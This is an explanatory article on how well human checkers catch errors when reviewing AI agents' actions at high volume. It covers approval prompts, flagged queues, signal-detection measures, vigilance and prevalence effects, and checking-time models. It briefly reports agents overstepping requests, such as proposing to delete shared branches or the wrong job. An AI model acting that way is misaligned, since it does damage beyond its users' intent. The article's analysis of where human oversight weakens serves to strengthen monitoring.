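# How much human checkers catch when they review automated actions at high volume

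## What a checker does and how the catch is measured

In human checking of automated actions, a person (the checker) reviews what a computer system proposes to do or has already done, and can stop, question or correct it. People do similar work at airport checkpoints, in breast-cancer screening and in pharmacies, where they look through long series of items, few of which have anything wrong with them. People now also check the work of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan a step, carry it out on a computer, look at the result and plan the next. An agent can take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to read a few hundred. The checker is usually a second safeguard, after the agent's training and any software filters its maker has added.

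Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode, for example. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in this mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and asks the user for permission with an approval prompt. Suppose a developer has told the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes to delete them, but the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In another example it takes from the log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job and the agent tried to delete whichever job had the closest name.

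For counting purposes, an error is an action that someone should have stopped or corrected, even if the command itself is valid. The delete command in the example is well formed and would do exactly what it specifies, so the checker can find the fault only by comparing it with what the developer wanted. The approval prompt may not help much with that comparison. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside that script run.

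People also disagree about which actions are errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Any measured catch rate therefore depends on who decided which actions were errors, especially the borderline ones.

### Four arrangements

Approving each action, as in Manual mode, puts the checker in front of every action of certain kinds before it takes effect. In principle the checker can stop anything. In practice the interruptions are constant, and many users choose to look later. When Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they oversee agents, 30.8% said they review changes step by step and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

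In a flagged queue, software classifies each of the agent's actions and holds back the risky ones for a person to check. The system's designers choose how many it holds back. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending people the irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work.

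Auditing a sample means reviewing a portion of completed actions, whether or not they looked suspicious. The audit comes too late to prevent an error, but it may allow a correction, and it also helps estimate how many errors are getting through. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a sampled piece of work, why it happened, and where someone could have intervened.

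Some checkers review finished work instead of individual actions. A programmer who receives a pull request, a bundle of code changes submitted for acceptance, sees the product of perhaps hundreds of actions but few of the actions themselves. If the agent uploaded a password along the way, the code may not show it. The bundles have also grown. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays one practitioner's account of a week's changes growing from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. It also notes that people still often treat line-by-line reading as the main form of human oversight.

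Real systems mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action, would take over routine approvals for most individual and team users. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the person. Some of these users then have engineers read the finished pull requests.

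Much of the work people do to control agents is not checking. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a set of 17 interviews, put a lot of effort into setting limits and agreeing on plans before the agent started, and rarely watched it live. This preparation lowers the number of errors, which changes what is left for the checker to find.

### Counting the catch

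Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are errors. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the checker stops, and the miss rate is the remainder. A query is any stop, question or rejection, and the false query rate is the share of sound items that the checker queries.

A catch rate means little without the false query rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the extreme example of a checker who detects every error by rejecting everything. Such a checker would also prevent the agent from getting any work done.

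A query is substantive if it exposes a real error, which is a slightly stricter test than stopping one. A developer who refuses the branch deletion because the command is long and ugly has prevented the damage by luck, and may well approve a tidier version later. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separately counts "right-reason hits", which are rejections that name the rule the item broke. The overseers in that study were language models, but the distinction also applies to people.

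Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 actions, of which 0.2% are errors. That makes 20 errors and 9,980 sound actions. With a catch rate of 60%, the checker stops 12 errors and misses 8. Yield, the number of errors caught per 1,000 items reviewed, is 1,000 times prevalence times catch rate, or 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the checker also has a false query rate of 1%, they query about 100 sound actions. They therefore raise about 112 queries, and if all 12 catches expose the real fault, about 11% of the queries are substantive. Almost nine in ten queries are false, even with a false query rate of only 1%, because sound actions far outnumber errors. At five seconds a prompt, the checker spends nearly 14 hours reading to catch the 12 errors.

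An earlier check might have stopped some of those 12 errors anyway. Marginal yield counts only the errors the checker catches that an earlier check missed. If a software filter had already caught 9 of the 12, the checker's marginal yield is 3 in 10,000, or 0.3 per 1,000, a quarter of the plain yield. The two catch rates alone aren't enough to calculate marginal yield, because it also depends on whether the filter and the checker tend to miss the same errors.

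Yield is the easiest of these quantities to collect, because an organisation needs only a log of confirmed catches. But a change in yield can have more than one cause. If it halves from 1.2 to 0.6 per 1,000, for example, the automated system may be making fewer errors, or the checkers may be missing more of them.

| For every 10,000 actions | Errors present | Caught | Missed | False queries | Substantive share of queries | Yield per 1,000 |
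|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 12 | 8 | about 100 | 11% | 1.2 |
| Errors become half as common; catch rate stays at 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | about 100 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Errors stay as common; catch rate falls to 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | about 100 | 6% | 0.6 |

The log of queries looks the same whether the agent has improved and makes fewer errors or the checker has grown less attentive. In the first case, fewer errors get past the checker than before, while in the second, 14 get past instead of 8. Only the number of missed errors distinguishes the two cases, and a missed error isn't logged unless someone finds it by other means.

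Measuring how much checkers catch requires an independent count of errors. Reid and colleagues recommend having people re-examine past cases with enough time and resources to settle the right answer, then comparing their findings with what checkers catch under ordinary load. Planted errors, which are known errors slipped into the items under review, serve the same purpose. A small audit is not enough, because a random sample of 500 actions from the example would contain one error on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none.

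The choice of arrangement also changes the figures before the checker reviews anything. Suppose software flags 300 of the 10,000 actions, and 15 of the 20 errors are among them. Prevalence in the queue is 5%, twenty-five times the prevalence among all actions. A checker with the same 60% catch rate stops 9 errors, for a yield of 30 per 1,000 items reviewed. But 5 errors never reached the queue, so the whole process stops only 45% of the 20 errors, compared with 60% when the checker reviews every action. Comparing the yields of two arrangements is misleading unless both use the same denominator.

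### Discriminability and criterion

A "less attentive" checker may have become worse at seeing errors, or may see them about as well as before but be more reluctant to object. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out faint signals, separates these two possibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal-detection task.

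The theory supposes that each item gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Errors give more on average than sound items do, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their spread: it describes how well the checker can tell errors from sound items, however ready they are to query. The criterion is how much evidence the checker needs before raising a query. In the standard version, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out and which assumes that both groups have the same spread,

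d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the catch rate, F is the false query rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A positive c means a checker who is reluctant to query. For the checker in the example, with H at 60% and F at 1%, d′ comes to about 2.58 and c to about 1.04.

If the catch rate falls to 30% because discriminability has dropped, perhaps because the checker has started to skim, the false query rate can stay at 1% while d′ drops to about 1.80, as in the bottom row of the table. (The formula also gives a higher c, of 1.43, but only because it measures c from the midpoint between the two groups, which has moved.) If the catch rate falls to 30% because the checker demands more evidence, with d′ still at 2.58, c rises to about 1.81 and the false query rate falls to just under 0.1%. The checker then raises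 about 16 queries in 10,000 actions, and 6 of them are substantive. The share of queries that are substantive rises from 11% to nearly 40%, so a manager who watched that share might conclude that the checker had improved, even though it now misses 14 of the 20 errors.

The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Clearer prompts might raise discriminability, but they would be less help to a checker who notices an odd command and approves it because the last four hundred were fine.

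### Three senses of stability

Whether a catch rate is stable depends on what else is changing.

A catch rate can be more or less stable within a session and across levels of prevalence. Researchers use the term vigilance decrement for a fall in detection with time spent on a monitoring task. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Yield falls with prevalence even if the catch rate stays the same. If prevalence drops from 0.2% to 0.02% and the catch rate holds at 60%, yield falls from 1.2 to 0.12 errors caught per 1,000 actions. If a prevalence effect also lowered the catch rate to 40%, yield would be 0.08.

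Stability over months covers the period in which a person gets used to a system. The obvious worry is automation complacency, which means checking a system less when it is usually right, though this could also set in within an afternoon. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines the related term automation bias as over-trusting an automated system because it has been reliable in the past. Automation bias is a belief that may lead to complacent behavior. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher. The survey relied on people's own reports of how careful they were and did not count the errors they missed.

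Anthropic calls the general problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term does not distinguish the three senses. A developer may be tired after two hours of prompts, may have seen no bad command all week, or may have come to trust an agent they have used since spring, and often all three are true at once. They are even harder to separate over months, because the agent is likely to improve, making errors rarer, while the checker is getting used to it. Experience may also make the checker better at recognising the errors that remain.

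A checker whose performance is stable in one sense may therefore not be stable in the others. For example, a checker could catch the same share of errors in the first and third hours of every session, yet catch a smaller share each month. To measure the effect of time within a session, a researcher has to spread errors of equal difficulty evenly over early and late items. Measuring change over months also requires the same kinds of error to appear at the same rate from month to month.

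## Models of why a catch rate falls or holds

A checker whose attention never wavers may still catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer, and under some conditions this is good judgement according to signal-detection theory. In other models, the catch rate falls because checkers get tired, their attention wanders, or they trust the system more than it deserves. The remedy depends on the cause, since a break helps a tired checker but not one who has concluded that most queries aren't worth raising.

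### The best criterion

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. Querying a sound item wastes time, and passing an error lets the damage happen. The checker does best to query an item whenever the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of querying it. In signal-detection terms, they should query when the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier this evidence is to come from an error than from a sound item) exceeds

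β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false query)/(cost of a miss)

where p is prevalence and correct decisions cost nothing. The first factor is the odds, before the checker has looked, that the item is sound. If both groups of items have the same spread, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. The catch rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false query rate Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

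For a checker with a d′ of 2, the rule gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false queries | Likelihood ratio required | Catch rate | False query rate | Errors caught per 10,000 items | False queries per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 of 100 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 84 of 100 | about 1,580 |
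| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% | 4 of 10 | about 160 |

In the second row, the checker can tell errors from sound items as well as before, but lets 90 errors in 100 through. This is the right choice when a false query counts as much as a miss, because keeping the catch rate at 84% would catch 74 more errors but add about 1,570 false queries. Even so, this checker is hardly worth having, since their misses and false queries total about 95 in 10,000 items, compared with 100 misses with no checker.

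If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false query, that ratio almost exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the best catch rate returns to 84%. False queries also rise again, and the checker raises about 1,670 queries, of which only 5% are substantive. Even so, no other policy does less total harm. If errors become ten times rarer again and the harms stay the same, the best catch rate drops to 44%.

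A fall in the catch rate can be rational if errors really have become rarer and the harm from a miss hasn't risen to match. A rational fall should also come with fewer false queries. The rule doesn't justify a fall caused by a loss of discriminability, which can leave the number of false queries unchanged.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a checker's behaviour how much worse they seem to consider a miss than a false query. In the earlier example, with a 60% catch rate, a 1% false query rate and a prevalence of 0.2%, the checker's criterion is the best one for somebody who thinks a miss is about 34 times as bad as a false query. If errors then become ten times rarer and the checker adjusts perfectly, the catch rate falls to about 26%. The right ratio depends on who bears the consequences. The developer doing the checking bears the full burden of each interruption, while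 a leaked password or a deleted branch may mostly harm other people. A criterion that is sensible for the checker can therefore be much too high for the organisation.

People move their criterion in the direction the rule gives. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from visual-search experiments and found that people demand much more evidence when targets are rare, with no reliable change in d′. This finding doesn't show that people move their criterion by the right amount.

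The rule also assumes that the checker knows the prevalence, which in practice they have to learn. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. They argue that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "nothing here", so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "nothing here" may start to wonder whether they would recognise a target at all, which lowers the criterion again. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become rarer. A developer who approves commands is seldom told whether each decision was right, so the prevalence effect may be smaller in agent approvals than in many laboratory experiments.

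### Stopping the search early

The calculation so far treats each item as a single piece of evidence, which suits a short command. A pull request has many places where a fault could be, so the checker has to decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence changes both the criterion people apply to each thing they look at and the quitting threshold, which governs how long they search before answering that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

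The case for a second setting comes from response times. Wolfe and Van Wert made targets very common, at 98% of trials in a simulated baggage search. The rare "absent" answers became much slower and false alarms rose, but "present" answers did not become fast. This counts against the idea that people simply get quick at whatever answer they give most often, and miss more targets because they are hurrying. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, while d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not.

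The catch rate is the product of the two settings, the share of places read and the share of faults recognised in them. Suppose a pull request changes 40 places in the code and one of them contains a fault. A checker who reads 30 of the 40, in no particular order, and recognises 80% of the faults they read will catch 60% of such faults. If they now read 20 places and recognise 60% of the faults there, the catch rate halves to 30%, though neither change looks drastic by itself.

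A checker who stops early also reads fewer sound lines that they might have queried, so their false queries fall too. In a log of queries, this can look like a raised criterion. But telling the checker to query on weaker suspicion won't do much about the 20 places they never read. Review times help to tell the two apart, because a falling quitting threshold shortens the reviews that end in approval.

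Like rarity, targets that turn up quickly can lower the threshold for giving up a search. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, people whose targets turned up sooner also gave up sooner when there was no target, by about 25% in one condition. If that carries over to checking, a run of glaring errors could lead a checker to skim and miss subtle ones. This seems worth remembering when choosing planted errors.

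The quitting-threshold model fits the review of separate items with a clear end, which a checker watching an agent work live doesn't have. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, point out that a quitting threshold can't directly explain misses in continuous monitoring. They attribute the low prevalence effect to activation thresholds, roughly how much something has to stand out before a person inspects it.

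### Why detection falls with time on task

The models above don't include fatigue, so the checker treats the thousandth item of the day the same way as the first, provided prevalence and costs are the same. Theories of the vigilance decrement try to explain the decline in detection over time on a task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that after more than 75 years of research, no single framework fully accounts for it.

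In traditional resource theories, monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources because the person has to keep comparing what they see with a standard held in memory. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes continuous work as leaving no time for the supply to refill. A break should therefore restore detection, a harder task should make it fall faster, and reward should help only while some of the supply remains. Studies reviewed in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* support the second prediction, since adding simultaneous tasks made detection decline more. Sleep deprivation also worsened the decline.

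Underload theories, by contrast, hold that the catch rate falls because the task demands too little. Bored people begin to respond automatically, and their minds wander. On this view, making the task easier can do harm, while making it somewhat harder or more varied may hold attention better. A break should help because it interrupts the monotony, so a change of work might help as much as resting. A bonus should help if it makes the items interesting again.

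In a third account, the mind keeps weighing the current task against other things it could be doing. *When do we experience effort?* describes, but rejects, Kurzban and colleagues' idea that the feeling of effort measures this opportunity cost. On this account, performance falls because attention shifts to whatever seems more rewarding, even though the person could still do the task. Raising the reward should then restore detection late in a session without rest, which is hard to explain with a strict depletion theory. A harder task should speed the decline unless the reward is also higher. Rest should matter less than whatever else is competing for attention, such as a phone on the desk.

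| Account | Rest | A harder task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores detection | Faster decline | Little help once the supply is low |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps by breaking the monotony | Slower decline, if the task becomes more engaging | Helps if it renews interest |
| Opportunity cost | Helps only if the alternatives lose their pull | Faster decline, unless the work pays better | Restores detection, even late in a session |

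Recent evidence favours some role for motivation. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise two new studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed both the growth of distraction and the fall in performance. They also describe a compromise, the resource-control theory, in which a person's resources remain but the person gradually loses the control needed to stay on the task. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the rival theories more thoroughly. It includes energy costs, opportunity costs and limits on processing, and adds a gradual weakening of the brain's effort-related processing units with use. A model with four causes can fit almost any result, so it is harder to disprove than the simpler theories.

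Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that one study found a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses over a session, but that later studies using the same method found only the changes in criterion and lapses to be robust. During a lapse, the person isn't taking in the item at all, so they miss a blatant error as easily as a subtle one.

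Ordinary signal-detection measures don't account separately for lapses. If the checker with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false query rate now approves 30% of items without reading them, but reviews the rest as well as before, the catch rate falls to 42% and the false query rate to 0.7%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of about 2.26, down from 2.58, and a criterion of 1.33, up from 1.04. An analyst would conclude that the checker had become less able to detect errors and more reluctant to query items, though neither is true of the items they read. Planting a few unmistakable errors would reveal the lapses, because an attentive checker should catch nearly all of them.

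It is unclear how well any of these theories fits a person approving an agent's actions. Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" only for low-intensity watching, where critical events are rare, and "sustained attention" for work that demands constant active processing. Clicking through routine prompts looks like vigilance, while reading a 10,000-line code change is closer to sustained attention. An underload theorist would worry more about missed problems in the prompts, and a depletion theorist would worry more about those in the code.

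### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how many minutes a sensible person should spend checking a piece of AI work. The model borrows from search theory, which Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If somebody searches steadily with no better idea of where the target is, the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found an error that is there is

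1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. The first few minutes find the most, and each later minute finds less.

In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q, the prevalence. Repairing an error that the checker finds costs R minutes. One that gets through costs c minutes later on, often somebody else's. (This c is a cost and has nothing to do with the criterion.) Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is worth it as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, times c − R, comes to more than one minute. Setting the two equal gives the best checking time,

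V* = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R)

and no checking at all when q is below q†. Lijo's example uses a κ of 5 minutes, an R of 10 and a c of 600, so an escaped error costs ten hours. That puts q† at about 0.85%. Working the formulas through for several error rates gives:

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors caught per 1,000 drafts | Errors let through per 1,000 drafts |
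|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0 | 5 |

The last column hardly changes while the catch rate falls sharply. The share of all drafts that go out with an unnoticed error, which Lijo calls the escape rate, stays at q† for every error rate above q†. The checker stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, which depends only on how much risk remains in the draft, how quickly errors turn up, and how much harm they do. A worse draft starts with more risk, so the checker takes longer to reduce that risk to the same level. A better AI system therefore saves the checker time but doesn't reduce the share of finished drafts with errors, until errors become so rare that checking isn't worthwhile at all. From then on every error gets through, but there are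 fewer of them.

In the table, the catch rate falls from 92% to 15% because the checker is doing exactly the right thing, and the number of escaped errors stays the same. To a manager who tracks only the catch rate, this would look like a breakdown in oversight. The manager could reduce escaped errors by making errors faster to find. In the example, cutting κ to 2 minutes lowers q† to about 0.34%.

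The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. Suppose κ is five seconds, so that five seconds of reading finds 63% of errors, and ignore repair time. If 0.2% of actions contain an error and each escaped error loses ten hours on average, the best checking time is about 13 seconds a prompt, which catches 93% of errors. Reading 10,000 prompts then takes about 37 hours. If an escaped error loses only one hour on average, the best checking time falls to just under two seconds and the catch rate to 31%. The right amount of checking depends heavily on how much time an escaped error loses, which few teams are likely to have measured.

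So far, the model assumes that the checker's belief about the error rate is correct. A checker who believes errors are m times rarer than they are, but still checks, spends κ ln m fewer minutes on each draft and lets through m times as many errors. Counting the later damage, the net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. With m = 10 and a 10% error rate, checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to less than one, and the catch rate drops from 92% to 15%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once the damage from missed errors is included. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are leads to a net loss of only about 7 minutes. If the true error rate lies between q† and m times q†, a checker who underestimates it by a factor of m doesn't check at all.

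It is therefore hard to tell from watching a checker whether they trust the system too much or are using good judgement. A glance of less than a minute that catches 15% of errors is the right amount of checking when the error rate is 1%, but far too little when it is 10%. Someone has to measure the error rate independently. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 carefully audited drafts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold.

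These results assume that each draft has at most one error that matters, that there are no false queries, and that the checker fixes the checking time in advance and reads the whole draft. If the checker instead stops at the first error, the escape rate falls slightly, from 0.84% at a 2% error rate to 0.60% at 30%. The logarithmic rule fails with other shapes of detection curve, but the over-trust result keeps the same direction. For any detection curve, a checker who expects fewer errors checks for the same time or less and lets through as many errors or more.

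Lijo tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers, whose instructions spelled out the costs. A reviewer told that 3% of drafts had errors, when 30% did, let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of its reports, compared with none when it was told the true rate. But the formula requires the amount of checking to vary by degree, and in 96% of reviews with a truthful error rate, the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything. People may not behave the same way.

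### A reviewer who wears out

In Lijo's model, checking one draft takes nothing away from the next. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops that assumption. Software scores each agent action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer, whose reliability falls with the number of actions already reviewed. The formula is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the load so far and C the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points with each further one until only a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action remains.

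Sending more actions to this reviewer reduces what the software lets through by itself, but it also tires the reviewer. In the simulation the best policy was to send part of the stream:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Dangerous actions getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
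| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The fatigue curve behind these numbers is an assumption and was not fitted to real reviewers. The paper states that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The curve omits breaks and recovery, and it starts from a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh. The 125 test actions came from a collection weighted towards hard cases, and 83 of them (66%) counted as dangerous. The simulation therefore can't show what share of a real agent's actions a person should see.

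For sending fewer actions to help, the software must also be good at choosing what to leave out. If 100 actions arrive in random order, 10 of them dangerous, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees them all catches between 5 and 6 of the 10 on average. If a filter sends the reviewer 30 actions that include 9 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches almost 9. But a filter that picks its 30 at random sends only 3 dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer catches about 3. Even on this pessimistic fatigue curve, a tired reviewer who sees everything catches more than a fresh one who sees a random selection.

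### What the models predict for each sense of stability

| Model | Later in a session | As errors become rarer | Over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | Stable | Falls, unless misses become costlier | Follows prevalence and costs; rises if the checker learns to recognise errors |
| Criterion and quitting threshold | Stable while prevalence is | Falls, with quicker approvals | Follows how often the checker has been meeting errors |
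| Depleted resources | Falls, recovers after rest | No direct effect | Stable if the checker rests enough between sessions |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Falls, most of all in dull work | Falls, if fewer errors make the work duller | Falls as the work becomes routine |
| Opportunity cost | Falls as other activities become more attractive | Falls, if finding errors is the reward | Depends on incentives |
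| Lijo's checking time | Stable | Falls to zero, with a constant escape rate until checking stops | Falls too far if trust outruns the system's record |
| Fatigue simulation | Falls once load exceeds capacity | No direct effect | No prediction, because the model has no recovery |

The models make clearly different predictions about a single session. The cost-based models predict that detection will stay the same if prevalence and incentives do, so a fall between the first and third hour would mean these models are incomplete. They can still explain a fall if the checker starts the session expecting more errors than there are and gradually corrects that expectation. An experimenter can guard against this by letting people practise at the true prevalence beforehand.

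Nearly all the models that make a prediction predict that the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, so observing a fall does little to distinguish between them. Incentives are a better test, because raising the penalty for a miss should bring the catch rate back up under the best-criterion model and Lijo's, while a checker who is simply exhausted should respond less. According to the subtitle of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reward does diminish the prevalence effect.

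Over months, the catch rate depends mostly on how the checker estimates the system's error rate. Lijo takes that estimate as given. Suppose instead that a checker bases it on the errors they catch and never learns about the rest. With the costs in Lijo's example and a true rate of 2%, they begin by catching 58% of errors, so the rate looks like 1.15%. They then check less, catch 26%, and see a rate of about 0.5%. This is below the threshold for checking, so they stop, and all the errors get through. At a true rate of 10%, the same process does little harm, because the estimate settles at about 9% and the checker continues to catch about 91% of errors. On this reasoning, the risky period is when a system is good enough to look safe to its checker but still makes enough errors for checking to be worthwhile, and telling the checker about the errors they missed would stop the decline in checking.

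## Laboratory tests of long watches and rare errors

In a laboratory, experimenters control how many errors appear and when, so they know exactly how many a person missed. They can therefore separate the effects of long sessions and rare errors, which checkers at work usually face together.

### Two hours at a clock

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth turned the job into a simple task and published the results in 1948. A person watched a pointer move round a blank clock face one step each second. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps and the person had to press a key, so about 0.7% of the movements were targets. Over two hours, people missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each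 later one, with most of the decline coming early before performance levelled off.

These figures don't show whether people became worse at seeing the jumps or less willing to report them. False key presses could settle this, but the two explanations differ by only one or two presses per person. For example, someone might catch 84% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 73% in the second, and start out by wrongly pressing the key on 0.1% of the ordinary steps, or about two times per half-hour. If they only became less willing to report jumps, false presses should drop to about 0.5 per half-hour. If they only became worse at seeing them, false presses should stay at about two.

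Later researchers have disagreed about why detections decline. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports that detections in vigilance experiments usually drop after 15 to 20 minutes, while false alarms increase and responses slow. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, because a stricter criterion for reporting targets would reduce false alarms. But in the studies that Hemmerich and colleagues reviewed, lapses and changes in criterion were more robust findings than changes in sensitivity.

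Baggage inspection seems to produce a different pattern. In an experiment by Ghylin and colleagues, which Buser summarises, people inspected X-ray images for four hours. Between the first and fourth hours, they became quicker and more reluctant to raise an alarm. Their detections and false alarms both fell, but their measured sensitivity did not.

One likely reason for the difference is how long the signal stays visible. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that vigilance experiments use signals that come and go, whereas a screening image stays up until the person moves on. Someone who looks away from Mackworth's clock for a second may miss a jump and be unable to see it again, while a baggage screener whose mind wanders can look at the bag again if they notice the lapse.

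### An hour of baggage images

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening at airport checkpoints to 20 minutes. Buser suspects that the limit comes from vigilance research. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested whether it suits the job by giving 71 professional screeners an hour-long test twice, three to five weeks apart. A gun, knife or bomb appeared in one in eight images in one test and in half the images in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the rest took no breaks.

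The screeners didn't get worse over the hour. Discriminability rose slightly between the first and second 20 minutes, perhaps because they were warming up. Breaks made no measurable difference to detection, although the screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

The criterion did move. After the first 20 minutes, screeners became more reluctant to report a threat when one image in eight contained one, and more willing when half did. In both cases the criterion then stayed stable for the rest of the hour. The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but they seem to have had to experience the rate before they fully adjusted to it. If the experiment had included only the lower prevalence, it would have been easy to mistake this adjustment for fatigue.

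This experiment is good evidence that a skilled person can keep up a difficult visual task for an hour. But a threat in every eighth bag is far more common than an error among the actions of a good agent, and a missed bomb in the test harmed nobody. The experiment does not show whether people could do as well over an hour with two errors in a thousand items.

It also showed how the choice of measure can mislead. By the usual formula for d′, screeners seemed better at telling threats from harmless bags when threats were rarer, even though they were also answering faster. Buser considers this implausible and blames the assumption that both groups of items have the same spread. Some threats are obvious and others barely visible, so evidence from bags with threats probably varies more than evidence from harmless ones. An alternative measure, da, allows for this:

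da = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the spread of the harmless items divided by that of the threats. The baggage data gave an s of about 0.65, and with s at 1 the formula reduces to d′.

For the checker in the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors with a false query rate of 1%, d′ is 2.58. Suppose s is 0.65 and the checker merely becomes more reluctant to query, so the false query rate falls to 0.1%. The catch rate falls to about 40%, da stays the same, and d′ rises to about 2.85. An analyst using the standard formula would report that the checker had become better at detecting errors, even though the checker now misses 60% of them instead of 40%.

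### When targets become rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background. Each picture stayed up until the person answered. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30%. They also became much faster at correctly answering that no tool was there. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of luggage, people missed 20% of targets when half the images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

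Experiments like this need many trials to produce little data. According to Wolfe's review, the low-prevalence part of the 2005 experiment had 2,000 trials. (The review gives the prevalence as 2%, but other accounts say 1%.) At 1%, those trials would include only 20 tools. Collecting 20 targets at 0.2% would take 10,000 trials, which helps explain why so few experiments go that low.

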